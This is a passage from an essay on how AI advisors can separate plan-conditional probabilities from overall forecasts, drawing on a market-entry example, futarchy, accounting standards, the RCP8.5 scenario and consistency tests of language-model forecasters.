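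The firm now has two forecasts, 0.32 from the plan and 0.25 from the reference class. Before deciding whether to average them, it can ask which of its estimates would have to change for the plan's forecast to fall to 0.25. If its probabilities for the three conditions are right, the chance of success when all three hold must be about 0.55 instead of 0.75. If the 0.75 is right, the chance of meeting all three conditions must be about 0.23 instead of 0.34. The firm should move its forecast towards 0.25 unless it has a good reason to expect better results than the firms in the reference class, such as a product that already sells well next door.

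Nobody seems to have tested this whole procedure on real plans, with a language model or with people. The numbers here come from an invented example, so they illustrate how the steps fit together but don't measure how accurate the result would be.

### One session or several?

The model could estimate all these probabilities together or in separate sessions. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the instructions for a commercial forecasting tool, recommends forecasting an outcome with and without a condition in the same run, because separate runs can give inconsistent estimates. The company gives no figures to support this, but when *OptimismBench* asked models about success and failure separately, the two probabilities often failed to add up to 100%.

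People have the same trouble, and careful wording reduces it. Williams and Mandel (2007), in *Do Evaluation Frames Improve the Quality of Conditional Probability Judgment?*, showed 40 students records of patients who did or didn't have a virus and an illness. Some students estimated how likely the illness was to be present when the virus was present. Others estimated how likely it was to be "present rather than absent". The probabilities of illness and no illness should add up to 100, but their total averaged 89 with the shorter question and 96 with the longer one. A model's question could likewise be worded "How likely is a distributor to sign rather than refuse?"

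Separate judgements can also reduce overconfidence. In *Option fixation*, Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007) gave people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. Participants were less overconfident if they judged each answer as though it were the only one offered. The researchers think people normally look for reasons to support the answer that seems familiar and barely consider the other, and that judging the answers separately makes them build a case for both.

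Separate sessions can also expose a contradiction that a single session would hide, because a model producing every figure together might adjust some to fit the others. Suppose a model gives the firm's usual figures for the conditions and the two branches, but in a fresh session directly predicts a 60% chance of meeting the target. With branches of 0.75 and 0.10, that prediction requires a 0.77 chance that all the conditions hold. The model's earlier estimate of that chance was 0.34, so its direct forecast probably left out most of the ways the conditions could fail.

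It therefore makes sense for the model to make its estimates in separate sessions first, look for contradictions, and then produce one coherent set of figures. Coherent figures can still be wrong, since a model can make its numbers agree by changing the wrong one.

### "Likely if we do X" and "X makes it likely"

A conditional probability can be accurate and still be a bad basis for advice. In *Deliberationally Useless Conditionals*, Krzyżanowska (2020) imagines that Charlie's friends want him to join them at an expensive hotel. One of them sees him at a car dealership and tells the others that if Charlie buys a Maserati, he can afford the hotel. That is reasonable, because people who buy a Maserati are usually rich, but Charlie can't make himself rich by buying one.

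The mistake is harder to spot in business. Suppose that 200 firms consider launching a product abroad. Half are strong and half are weak, and most of the firms that launch are strong:

| | Launched | Grew quickly | Didn't launch | Grew quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong firms | 80 | 56 (70%) | 20 | 13 (65%) |
| Weak firms | 20 | 4 (20%) | 80 | 20 (25%) |
| All firms | 100 | 60 (60%) | 100 | 33 (33%) |

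Firms that launched were almost twice as likely to grow quickly. If the firms are otherwise alike, though, launching raised a strong firm's chance by five points and lowered a weak firm's by five. Had all 200 launched, 45% would have grown quickly, the same as if none had. Fast growth was therefore likely among firms that launched because strong firms launched more often, not because launching made it likely. A weak firm that launched because of the 60% figure would reduce its chances.

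An investor who knows only that a firm has launched can reasonably use the 60%, since the launch is evidence that the firm is strong. Managers who are still deciding whether to launch need to know what launching would change.

This distinction is central to a dispute over conditional prediction markets. In an ordinary prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price is roughly the event's probability. In a conditional market, traders get their money back if the condition isn't met. The economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, a system of government that would use these markets to choose policies. Officials would compare the market's estimates of the results of adopting and rejecting a policy, then choose the option with the better expected result.

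The blogger Dynomight objects in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that a conditional price shows what to expect after observing a decision, which can differ from what the decision would cause. In the example of the 200 firms, traders who couldn't tell strong firms from weak ones would price fast growth at about $0.60 if a firm launches and $0.33 if it doesn't, so a weak firm that followed the market would launch. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made the same objection earlier and concluded that nobody who chooses actions for their effects should rely on such markets.

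Hanson had already listed this problem, as "decision selection bias", in his slides for an early talk, *Conditional Markets*. The slides use the example of a market on whether war will follow if the United States moves troops. A government may move troops because it has secret evidence that war is coming. War would then be more likely after a troop movement, even if the troops helped to prevent it.

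In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, his reply to Dynomight, Hanson says one solution is to use prices conditional on random decisions. If a coin toss decides which firms launch, strong and weak firms are equally likely to do so, and the market price for fast growth should be about $0.45 either way. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, Dynomight had also suggested randomising, so the two disagree more about how serious the flaw is than about the remedy. Randomising requires someone to obey the coin even when it picks the worse option. If officials randomise only one decision in a thousand, traders will rarely earn anything from knowing a policy's effects, unless the market raises the stakes to compensate.

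The bias also depends on decision-makers knowing something that traders don't. If managers couldn't tell whether their own firm was strong, traders would learn nothing about its strength from the decision to launch, and the conditional price would be a better guide.

Language models have a similar problem, because much of their training text about foreign launches describes firms that chose to launch. FutureSearch has a separate tool that forecasts the outcome of each option when the user controls the choice. Someone using an ordinary model could ask it to suppose that a coin toss had made the decision, and to state the information it has about this particular firm. The model may need that instruction, since Zhang and Coston found that models often estimated the wrong quantity until they were told which one the user needed.

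### When to stop listing conditions

A list of assumptions could go on indefinitely. The firm's plan also assumes that its warehouse won't burn down and that its staff won't all resign. Dewar and colleagues accept that planners can never know whether they have found every assumption. They set no maximum, but consider 2,000 assumptions "clearly too many". They suggest starting with a generous list and shortening it by asking which assumptions could fail within the plan's timescale. If the list is still too long, planners can raise the standard for what counts as important, but the organisation's leaders should approve the cuts. An AI advisor could follow the same rule by showing the user which conditions it has left out.

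A forecast can leave some conditions unlisted as long as its probability accounts for them. Even with the licence, the distributor and the manager, the firm has a 25% chance of missing its target, and that figure should include the risk of fires, resignations and problems nobody has thought of.

Adding a condition to the list therefore requires changing the other numbers too. Suppose the firm adds "no rival cuts its prices", with a probability of 0.95. The 0.75 already allowed for price cuts, so the chance of success if all four conditions hold should rise to about 0.78. The overall forecast should stay at 0.32 because the firm has learned nothing new. If the model leaves the 0.75 unchanged, it counts the same risk twice and the forecast falls to 0.31. The error is small, but ten such additions would lower the forecast to 0.23.

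### Multiplying many rough guesses

Even without double counting, multiplying many probabilities can make almost any plan look hopeless. If a plan has ten necessary steps, and each has a 95% chance of success if the earlier ones succeed, the whole plan has about a 60% chance. At 85% per step, that falls to about 20%. Few people can reliably distinguish 95% from 85% for a step such as "the distributor's staff learn the product in time".

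Random errors in the estimates may partly cancel out, but errors in the same direction compound. Students in Williams and Mandel's study underestimated probabilities above 40%, and the error grew as the true probability approached 100%. Anyone who underestimates the steps of a plan this way will make each step seem slightly too risky and the whole plan far too risky.

Another error is to estimate every step as if the earlier ones provided no information. Suppose a project needs ten permits from one ministry. There is an 80% chance that the minister supports the project and will grant them all, and a 20% chance that she opposes it and will refuse them all. Each permit has an 80% chance on its own, and multiplying the ten probabilities gives about 11%. But the true chance of getting all ten is 80%, because if she grants the first permit, she will grant the rest. Most real steps are less closely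 linked than this, so the error is usually smaller.

Skipping the multiplication is still risky, because people who judge a whole plan at once tend to overestimate the chance that every step will succeed. Multiplying many cautious guesses can easily produce an underestimate, but a forecaster can reduce this error by merging steps that depend on the same thing, such as the ten permits, and keeping only a handful of conditions.

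The forecaster can check the step probabilities against a reference class of similar plans. If ten steps at 0.8 each give a plan an 11% chance, but 35% of similar plans succeed, the steps would need to average about 0.9 for the two figures to agree. The forecaster can then reconsider whether 0.8 was too low for each step, given that all the earlier steps had succeeded.

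## How should a plan be labelled so that readers keep its conditions in mind?

The firm's managers now have an overall forecast of 0.32, based on three conditions. The directors, bankers and investors who will act on the plan are unlikely to study the calculation. They will read a page or two, perhaps written by an AI model, and their decisions will depend partly on how the forecast is worded and where the conditions appear.

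### What AI advice does to its readers

People can become more optimistic in their forecasts after consulting a chatbot. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, describe an experiment with about 300 managers and executives. Each looked at a recent chart of AI chipmaker Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price a month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them to discuss the stock in small groups or to consult ChatGPT on their own. Afterward, everyone made a second forecast.

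Çelebi (2025) reports in *AI made executives worse at stock picking* that managers who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to one another lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, and the other group's proved more accurate. The ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a price with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence.

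The accuracy result is the least reliable, because the experiment covered one stock over one month. Lower forecasts do better when the price disappoints, and the ChatGPT users might have been more accurate if Nvidia's shares had jumped. Decimals are also an odd measure of confidence, since a manager could have copied them from the chatbot's answer. The rise in optimism is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on what the shares did next. But the experiment had no third group that reconsidered its forecasts alone, so it is hard to know how much of the $7.31 gap came from ChatGPT and how much from cautious colleagues. The managers also used an older version of ChatGPT with no live market data.

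The researchers suspect that ChatGPT, working from past prices, encouraged managers to assume that the rise would continue. If so, the new forecasts depended on a condition ("if the trend holds") that some managers took for granted. The experiment didn't test whether pointing out the condition would have helped.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, studied the effect of wording more directly. They recruited 45 speakers each of French, German and Japanese, all of whom also knew English. Participants saw difficult geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, with the first few words of an AI model's reply, such as "I think it's...", and decided whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves. They never saw the answer, so they had to judge mostly by the wording.

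In English, people relied on 66% of the replies that began confidently. They relied less on replies that hedged, and most on plain replies that began with something like "The answer is..." and didn't mention certainty. Most sentences in a plan are plain in this way, such as "The firm will open its local office in spring."

A hedge helps readers only if the model hedges where it is more likely to be wrong. Rathi and colleagues told three models to include hedges when answering test questions. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it sounded sure, though 11% of its confident answers in English were wrong. Two Llama 3.1 models were about equally accurate however they phrased their answers, so readers couldn't use their hedges to judge which answers were more likely to be right. The researchers then multiplied how often people relied on confident replies by how often those replies were wrong.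 They estimated that an English reader would rely on a wrong answer about 7% of the time when GPT-4o sounded sure, and 25% of the time when the smaller Llama did.

All three models are now old, and trivia answers have no conditions. Readers might treat "I think", which expresses the writer's uncertainty, quite differently from "if the regulator agrees", which gives them something specific to check.

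Senior people may be especially ready to accept what an AI model tells them. In August 2026, the research company Charter surveyed 5,002 American office workers who use AI at work. Peck (2026) reports in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* that 32.8% of executives and 34.8% of managers said they trusted AI more than their own judgement, compared with 16.3% of other workers. The survey didn't measure whether people follow AI advice when a lot depends on it. In another 2026 poll, which O'Bannon describes in *Workplace Trust in AI*, 97% of workers said they turn first to their own judgement or a colleague's. This doesn't necessarily contradict Charter's results, because the poll wasn't limited to people who use AI, and someone can consult her own judgement first and still trust it less.

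A label that only makes readers doubt a plan may not change what they do. In Charter's research, reported in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026), 81% of executives said they always or usually check AI output before using it, compared with 71% of workers. Yet executives were 3.3 times as likely as workers to use output they doubted. Brian Elliott, who co-led the research, thinks this is because executives are less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake.

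### Forecasts and projections in accounting

American accountants have rules about which kinds of conditional statement may go to which readers. *AT Section 301*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), distinguishes financial forecasts from financial projections. A forecast presents the results that management expects, given the conditions it expects to exist and what it expects to do. A projection presents the results management would expect "given one or more hypothetical assumptions", which it doesn't necessarily expect to come true. Thomson Reuters describes a projection as a "what if" analysis. The firm's 75% belongs in a projection, and its 32% is closer to a forecast.

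A company may give a forecast to anyone, but it may give a projection on its own only to people negotiating with it directly, such as a bank considering a loan, because they can ask about the assumptions. Someone reading a prospectus for the company's shares can't ask, so a projection may go to the public only as a supplement to a forecast. In the market-entry example, the firm could show its bank the 75% alone, but it couldn't print that figure in a prospectus without the 32% beside it.

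Accountants must also refuse to put together a projection that doesn't identify its hypothetical assumptions. They may accept some other omissions, but not the omission of significant assumptions. The model wording for their report repeats the assumption in its warning that even if "the loan is granted and the plant is expanded", actual results will usually differ from the projected ones. The report also states what the projection is for and names the people who may use it.

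An accountant who makes the assumptions and works out the figures herself may not call the result a forecast or a projection unless the company's management reviews her assumptions and adopts them as its own. This rule fits AI advisors well, because a model that drafts a plan is in the accountant's position. The firm's managers know things about the distributor that the model doesn't, and the forecast isn't really theirs until they have accepted or changed the model's 0.6.

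The definition of a forecast still allows the mistake it is meant to prevent if the forecaster judges each condition separately. Suppose the firm's finance director asks herself whether she expects the licence, then the distributor, then the hire. She answers yes each time and issues figures that assume all three under the heading "forecast", although the three will probably not all come true. To apply the definition sensibly, she has to ask whether she expects all three to come true.

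The standard also governs only what accountants write, so it is not evidence that investors understand it. Few people outside the profession would think "forecast" and "projection" mean different things.

### How a worst case became "business as usual"

Climate scientists use "projection" in almost the same way. A projection is what a climate model shows for an assumed path of emissions, while a prediction is what scientists expect to happen. Readers can easily forget the assumption, as happened with the emissions path called RCP8.5.

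RCP8.5 was the highest of four "representative concentration pathways" that researchers prepared for climate modellers around 2011. The number is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. Hausfather (2019) reports in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* that its creators meant it as a very high path, above about 90% of the published scenarios without climate policy, and stated that "no likelihood or preference is attached" to any of the four. But the paper that set it out also described it as "a high-emission business as usual scenario". Keywan Riahi, the lead author, meant that it was at the high end of the business-as-usual range, and told Hausfather he wished he had been clearer.

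Other researchers repeated "business as usual" and dropped "high-emission". RCP8.5 was the only one of the four scenarios built without any climate policy, so it became the default picture of a world that does nothing about climate change. Hundreds of papers used the phrase "business as usual". One of them, *Projecting potential distribution of Eucryptorrhynchus scrobiculatus Motschulsky and E. brandti (Harold)*, a study of where two weevils might spread, called the scenario "perhaps the most likely".

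That belief was understandable at the time. Hausfather, Peters and Forster recall in *On the death of RCP8.5* (2026) that global emissions had grown by 30% in the decade before RCP8.5 appeared, and that clean energy was expensive. In one study, the Nobel laureate William Nordhaus and his co-authors estimated a 35% chance of exceeding RCP8.5 by 2100.

Most other estimates were far lower. In a survey that Hausfather described in 2019, energy experts gave RCP8.5 a 5% chance if there were no climate policy. Many countries already had climate policies, so the unconditional probability should have been lower still. A later study, *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*, put the chance that emissions in 2100 would exceed those of SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, well below 1%. Researchers write scenarios to explore possibilities, not as a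 random sample of possible futures, so the fact that RCP8.5 was above 90% of published scenarios didn't imply a 10% chance.

In 2020, Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in the journal *Nature* that scientists should stop presenting the worst-case emissions scenario as the most likely one. Few people defended the label "business as usual" after that, but they disagreed about how much it mattered. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the label but thought the change "not very substantive". The Center for Progressive Reform, in *RCP 8.5 Is Fine, Actually*, accepts that such high emissions are unlikely but wants researchers to keep using the scenario, particularly to study local effects. The scenario is also useful for technical reasons. Greater warming is easier to separate from natural ups and downs in a simulation, and lower emissions could lead to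 similar heating if warming releases more carbon from thawing ground than expected.

Harsher critics think a better label made things worse. According to an essay from AEI, a Washington think tank, researchers often cite the *Nature* article to justify using RCP8.5 as a "worst case scenario", even though earlier work had cast doubt on whether the scenario was plausible. This is a fair warning for anyone who labels plans, because an accurate label doesn't improve the numbers under it and can make a bad scenario seem respectable.

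In 2022, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, sided with critics of the "business as usual" label. Climate Matters' *RCP-8.5* quotes the panel's conclusion that high-end scenarios can be very useful but should not be presented as business as usual.

In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues published the design of a new set of scenarios in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* and judged that the emissions in SSP5-8.5 had become implausible. President Trump responded that the United Nations' climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" Like the weevil researchers, he treated a conditional statement as a prediction, but he concluded that it had failed. RCP8.5 described what would happen if emissions followed a certain path, so it isn't wrong if they take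 a different one, just as the firm's 75% isn't wrong if the regulator refuses the licence.

The old label also makes progress harder to measure. Today's policies lead to about 1.7°C less warming by 2100 than the old worst case, RCP8.5. Someone who thought the world was heading for RCP8.5 would credit policy and technology with the whole difference. Hausfather, Peters and Forster credit them with about 0.7°C, because the average scenario without climate policy had less warming than RCP8.5.

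The new scenarios have plainer names, such as "high", "medium" and "low", and the old no-policy baselines are gone. But "medium" could mislead people too. It extends the policies in force in 2025, and its designers warn against considering it the "most likely" future (Hausfather 2026, *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*). They give no probabilities because the methods for producing them need judgements that many researchers in the field don't share. That is a defensible choice, but without probabilities, a hurried reader may take "medium" to mean what will probably happen.

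Merely stating that something isn't a forecast seems to do little to stop readers from treating it as one. RCP8.5 and *AI 2040: Plan A* both came with such a statement, and many readers still took *Plan A* for a forecast. The accountants' rule goes further, since it would have required the climate researchers to publish a forecast alongside their worst case.

### Words or numbers

An advisor can give a forecast in words ("likely") or in figures. Words are easier to read, but people disagree about what they mean. Rathi and colleagues asked three people per language to sort GPT-4o's phrases into weak, moderate and strong certainty. Agreement was 0.45 among the English speakers and 0.26 among the Mandarin speakers, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed most about whether a phrase was moderate or strong.

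Phrases about certainty also change meaning between languages, even for the same reader. The people who knew both English and Japanese relied more on Japanese replies than on English ones whenever the reply contained such a phrase, including a hedge. A Japanese speaker may hear "I think" as ordinary politeness. If an AI model translates the firm's plan for a partner abroad, "we think" may convey less doubt than intended, but the 32% figure will stay the same.

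Readers interpret a label such as "very likely" more accurately when a number appears beside it. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from IPCC reports, which use "very likely" only for probabilities above 90%. Readers took the phrase to mean something much less certain, but they came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence included the numbers.

Words like "likely" also let the writer of a plan avoid deciding which probability she means. The sentence "The firm is likely to reach its target once it has the licence" is false, because the chance at that point is 41%. Success becomes likely once the firm also has its distributor and its manager. A writer who has to give a figure is more likely to notice the difference.

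The firm's calculation gives 0.3184, but it relies on rough guesses about a regulator and a distributor, which support nothing more precise than "about 32%" or "about one in three". An advisor who reported 31.84% would invite the kind of confidence that the Nvidia researchers saw in forecasts with decimals.

### Three versions of the same advice

The first version of the firm's advice buries the conditions among the steps of the plan:

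> The firm should enter the new country. It has a 75% chance of reaching its sales target by the end of the second year. It will obtain a licence this summer, sign a distributor in the autumn, hire a local manager over the winter and open its office in spring.

All three conditions appear, but as items in a timetable. In the trivia experiment, people relied most on plain statements like these. Even a cautious reader who knows that regulators sometimes refuse licences can't tell whether the 75% already allows for a refusal. If she assumes it does, she will be far too optimistic.

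The second version keeps all of that text and adds a disclaimer at the end:

> These figures assume that the regulator grants the licence, a distributor signs and the firm finds a manager. Actual results may differ.

This is an improvement, since the reader now knows that the 75% is conditional and what it depends on. But she doesn't know how far to lower it. Suppose she also knows that the chance is 10% if any condition fails. If she thinks each condition has a 90% chance, given the ones before it, her overall forecast will be 57%. If she thinks each has a 50% chance, it will be 18%. Most readers won't do this calculation, and 75% is the only figure they have.

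The disclaimer can also be lost when someone copies only the first two sentences into an email. Hundreds of papers similarly repeated the label "business as usual" without the original paper's caveat that "no likelihood or preference is attached". The disclaimer's last sentence is also true of every plan, so readers learn nothing about this one from it.

General warnings might even do harm. In 2023, McGlauflin reported in *Fortune* on research by the consulting firm BCG in which some people had half an hour of training on ChatGPT, covering its limitations and how to write prompts. They did worse on a business problem than people with no training, apparently because the training had made them overconfident. A lesson is different from a disclaimer, and the tool was an early one, but the result is a reason to doubt that a sentence about limitations will make readers careful.

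The third version puts the conditions and both probabilities at the top:

> The firm has about a 32% chance of reaching its sales target by the end of the second year. The chance is 75% if it gets a licence, signs a distributor and hires a local manager, and 10% if any of these does not happen. The regulator decides first, so the firm should prepare now but commit the $1 million only once it has the licence.

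Here the first sentence is still accurate if someone quotes it alone. It gives the 75% and its conditions together, so a reader can only drop the conditions deliberately. If the regulator refuses the licence, the reader can look up how that changes the forecast. A director who disagrees with the advisor about the licence can say so, and they can work out how much the disagreement matters.

The evidence for this version is indirect. It comes from how people treat confident and hedged trivia answers, what happened to one climate scenario, and rules that accountants adopted because they seemed sensible. None of the experiments described here tested what readers remembered. Researchers could test this inexpensively by giving each version to a different group of managers and, a week later, asking each manager for the firm's chance of reaching its target and for the chance if the regulator has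 refused the licence. The right answers are 32% and 10%. A manager who answers 75% to the first question has remembered the conditional figure but forgotten its conditions, while one who answers 32% to both has remembered the forecast but not what it depends on.

The third version might do worse in such a test than it seems likely to, because it contains three percentages and a hopeful reader may remember the highest after a week. It will also go out of date when the regulator decides, because the 32% will then become either 41% or 10%. Accountants deal with this problem by dating their reports and stating that they take no responsibility for updating them. A firm can do better by naming the event that should prompt a new forecast, here the licence decision.

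### Readers who don't want conditions

Advisors may object that busy people skip qualifications, or think less of an advisor who includes them. Elliott says many executives have to produce answers quickly, and that AI suits those who are "seldom wrong" and "never in doubt". Rathi and colleagues mention a similar suspicion that language models sound certain partly because the people who rate their answers prefer it.

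Some of this resistance shows that the label is working. In the trivia experiment, a hedge made people more willing to look the answer up, which is sensible if the model is unsure. A board that hesitates over a plan with a 32% chance of success has understood it. Hedging becomes a problem when an advisor hedges everything, because readers then trust even its good advice less, or learn to ignore the hedges. This is a reason to state only the few conditions that would change the forecast a lot, and to put the others, such as the exchange rate and the warehouse fire, in an appendix.

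Length is a weaker objection than it seems, because the third version is shorter than the second, though it leaves out the timetable to make room. People also don't always want to hear that a plan will work. Tenney and colleagues found that people recommend less optimism to someone who has decisions to make.

How much qualification a forecast needs also depends on whether the reader can ask questions. A founder talking to an AI model can ask where the 75% came from, so a short answer may be enough for her. But she may paste that answer into a memo for her investors, who can't ask the model about it. The model usually has no information about where its text will end up, so it is safer to write every headline forecast as if its readers can't ask questions.

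Some people will read only the recommendation, or will doubt the figures and go ahead anyway, as many of Charter's executives say they do. The last sentence of the third version may be the most useful part for them, because it turns a condition into an instruction. A manager who ignores all three percentages but waits for the licence still won't spend $1 million on a market the firm isn't allowed to enter.

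## How can one test whether an AI advisor keeps plans and predictions apart?

An AI advisor might label the firm's 32% and 75% correctly in one conversation, then report 75% as the forecast in the next. A firm choosing an advisor needs to know how often it makes this mistake. The most direct test is to wait and see which plans succeed, but this is slow, and many conditional forecasts can't be tested this way because their conditions are never met. A tester can also check an advisor's answers for contradictions, or use invented cases with known answers.

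### Scoring a forecast against events

A standard way to grade probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. For the firm that wants to meet its sales target in a new country, the scores look like this:

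| Forecast | Score if the firm meets its target | Score if it misses | Expected score if the true chance is 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

An advisor that gives the conditional 0.75 as its forecast can expect a much worse Brier score than one that says 50% about everything. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means an honest forecast earns the best expected score. If the true chance is p and the advisor says q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The advisor can change only the second term, which is zero when q equals p.

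A single result is weak evidence of which advisor is better. If the firm meets its target, the advisor that said 0.75 will score better than the one that said 0.32. But over 20 independent plans with the same odds, the advisor that said 0.32 would have the better average score about 97% of the time.

### Conditional forecasts that nobody can score

The 0.75 is a correct conditional forecast, and it deserves a score of its own. But nobody can score it unless the firm gets its licence, its distributor and its manager. The same problem affects most of the firm's other figures:

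| Forecast | Probability | How often events allow a score |
|---|---|---|
| The firm gets a licence | 0.70 | Always |
| A distributor signs, given a licence | 0.60 | 70% of the time |
| The firm hires a manager, given both | 0.80 | 42% |
| The firm meets its target, given all three | 0.75 | 34% |
| The firm meets its target, given that any of them fails | 0.10 | 66% |
| The firm meets its target, overall | 0.32 | Always |

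To collect 100 scores for forecasts like the 0.75, a researcher would need about 300 plans. An advisor can also protect its record by adding conditions. If a forecast depends on ten steps, each with a 0.8 chance given the ones before it, only 11% of such forecasts will be scored. A tester should therefore require an overall forecast for every plan, which can always be scored, and grade the conditional forecasts separately when their conditions are met. Separate scores also help locate mistakes, since an advisor may know how well firms do once they have a licence but be poor at predicting whether regulators will grant one.

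### Deciding whether a condition came true

Events often meet a condition only roughly. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which combined projections from several research teams, had this problem on a large scale. From February 2021 to November 2022, it published 14 rounds of projections for weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths, some reaching a year ahead. Each round had four scenarios, usually made by combining two pairs of assumptions, such as high or low vaccination with a more or less contagious variant.

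In *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) had to judge which scenarios came close enough to events to score, because none matched exactly. They first discarded every week after an unanticipated variant became dominant, which removed 79 of 400 weeks. Such variants disrupted half of the rounds, after an average of 22 weeks. For the remaining weeks, the researchers compared each scenario's assumptions with data on vaccination and variants, and kept the closest scenario. In seven rounds they couldn't choose between two scenarios and kept both. This left 31% of the original scenario-weeks (a scenario-week is one scenario in one week).

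They chose each scenario by its assumptions, regardless of how accurate its projection had been. Picking the most accurate projection each time would have made the modellers look much better than they were.

Even in the weeks that Howerton and colleagues kept, the projections were overconfident. The combined projection gave ranges that should have contained the true number of cases 95% of the time but did so only 79% of the time. For a typical individual model, the figure was 40%. Two rounds correctly allowed for how contagious the Delta variant would be, yet they missed the size and timing of its wave. The researchers think this was partly because vaccine protection faded unexpectedly fast and people changed their behaviour, neither of which was among the stated conditions.

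Good scores can also come from luck. If the models were sound, the scenarios closest to what happened should have produced the best projections, but they did so in only 57% of comparisons. In some of the other comparisons, errors in the assumptions and errors in the model probably cancelled out.

The researchers couldn't find good data on some conditions, such as how far people had complied with restrictions, so they had to treat every assumption about compliance as realistic. An AI advisor's conditions will cause the same trouble if they are vague. A tester can't say for certain whether the firm "found a good distributor", but can check whether "a distributor with at least 50 shops signed a contract by 31 December". The tester should also decide in advance how to treat near misses, such as a distributor with 45 shops.

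Howerton and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to run the models again with corrected assumptions. This would be fairly easy with a language model. A tester could keep an old copy of the model, tell it which conditions came true, and ask for a new forecast of the result. The copy must have been trained only on data from before the result, and must have no way to look the result up.

### Looking for contradictions

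A tester can check whether an advisor's probabilities are consistent before the outcomes are known, because they must satisfy P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). Suppose the tester asks three questions in separate conversations, and the advisor gives a 70% chance of a licence, a 60% chance of a distributor if there is a licence, and a 55% chance of getting both. The first two answers imply a 42% chance of both, so at least one of the three must be wrong.

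Anyone who bets at such prices can lose money whatever happens. For example, suppose a contract pays $1 if an event occurs and is priced in dollars at the advisor's probability for that event. A trader sells the advisor a contract on "licence and distributor" for $0.55. From the advisor, she buys a contract on "distributor, if there is a licence" for $0.60, refunded if there is no licence, and six tenths of a contract on the licence for $0.42.

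| The trader's gain or loss | No licence | Licence only | Licence and distributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells "licence and distributor" | +$0.55 | +$0.55 | −$0.45 |
| Buys "distributor, if there is a licence" | $0 | −$0.60 | +$0.40 |
| Buys 0.6 of "licence" | −$0.42 | +$0.18 | +$0.18 |
| Total | +$0.13 | +$0.13 | +$0.13 |

Her certain profit of 13 cents matches the 13 points between 55% and 42%.

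The law of total probability provides a check on the firm's main forecast. Suppose an advisor gives the usual probabilities for the three conditions, so that all of them hold with probability 0.336. It puts the chance of success at 75% if they do, and then says that the overall chance is 70%. Let x be the chance of success if at least one condition fails:

0.70 = 0.336 × 0.75 + 0.664 × x

This gives x = 0.67. The advisor must therefore believe that the firm has a 67% chance of meeting its target even when the conditions fail. If so, the conditions hardly matter, and it is odd to have built the plan around them. More likely, the advisor started from 75% and took off a little for safety.

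The tester can find out by asking for x directly. If the advisor answers 10%, it has contradicted itself. If it answers 67%, its figures are consistent, but it should explain how the firm would sell so much without a licence. An overall forecast above 92% would contradict the other figures whatever x was, because even if success were certain after the condition failed, the total would be only 0.252 + 0.664 = 0.916.

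### Do coherent forecasters predict better?

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether contradictions reveal bad forecasting. They took questions from forecasting sites and news articles, combined them into groups whose answers should obey one of ten rules of probability, and put each question to the model separately. They measured each contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee herself with a more elaborate version of the bets above. They counted a violation when the answers were at least as inconsistent as giving two rival parties a combined 110% chance of winning the same election.

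The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini, all long since replaced. By this standard, o1-mini broke the rule for P(A and B) in 41% of the groups built from forecasting sites and 66% of those built from news.

Forecasters that broke this rule more badly also had worse Brier scores. The correlation was 0.92 for the forecasting-site questions and 0.71 for the news questions. Paleka and colleagues note that better models may be better at both tasks, and that they tested only a limited selection of models. Still, a model's error rate on a general knowledge test correlated less with its Brier score (0.55 and 0.38), so violations of the rule seem to measure more than general ability.

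Other rules were much less informative. The law of total probability, which caught the advisor that said 70%, had correlations of only 0.20 and −0.11, though they were 0.77 and 0.06 with a different measure of inconsistency. A tester can still use the law to catch an advisor whose forecast contradicts its own plan, but passing this test is poor evidence of accuracy.

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question can still pass some consistency checks. Its answers satisfy the law of total probability, and its probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 100%. But it fails the rule that P(A and B) equals P(A) × P(B given A), because it answers 0.5 for P(A and B) and the product is 0.25.

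Paleka and colleagues also tried correcting GPT-4o-mini by asking it related questions and adjusting its forecasts to remove the contradictions. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other rules.

Newer models do better on simple checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models did very well when the questions concerned different outcomes of the same event, such as which of several candidates would win, but it didn't test conditional forecasts this way. How the tester asks also matters. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) asks for related probabilities in separate chats and then together in one chat, and treats coherence within a single chat as the weaker result. The firm's managers need coherence across separate chats, since they may ask about the licence in March and the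 sales target in June.

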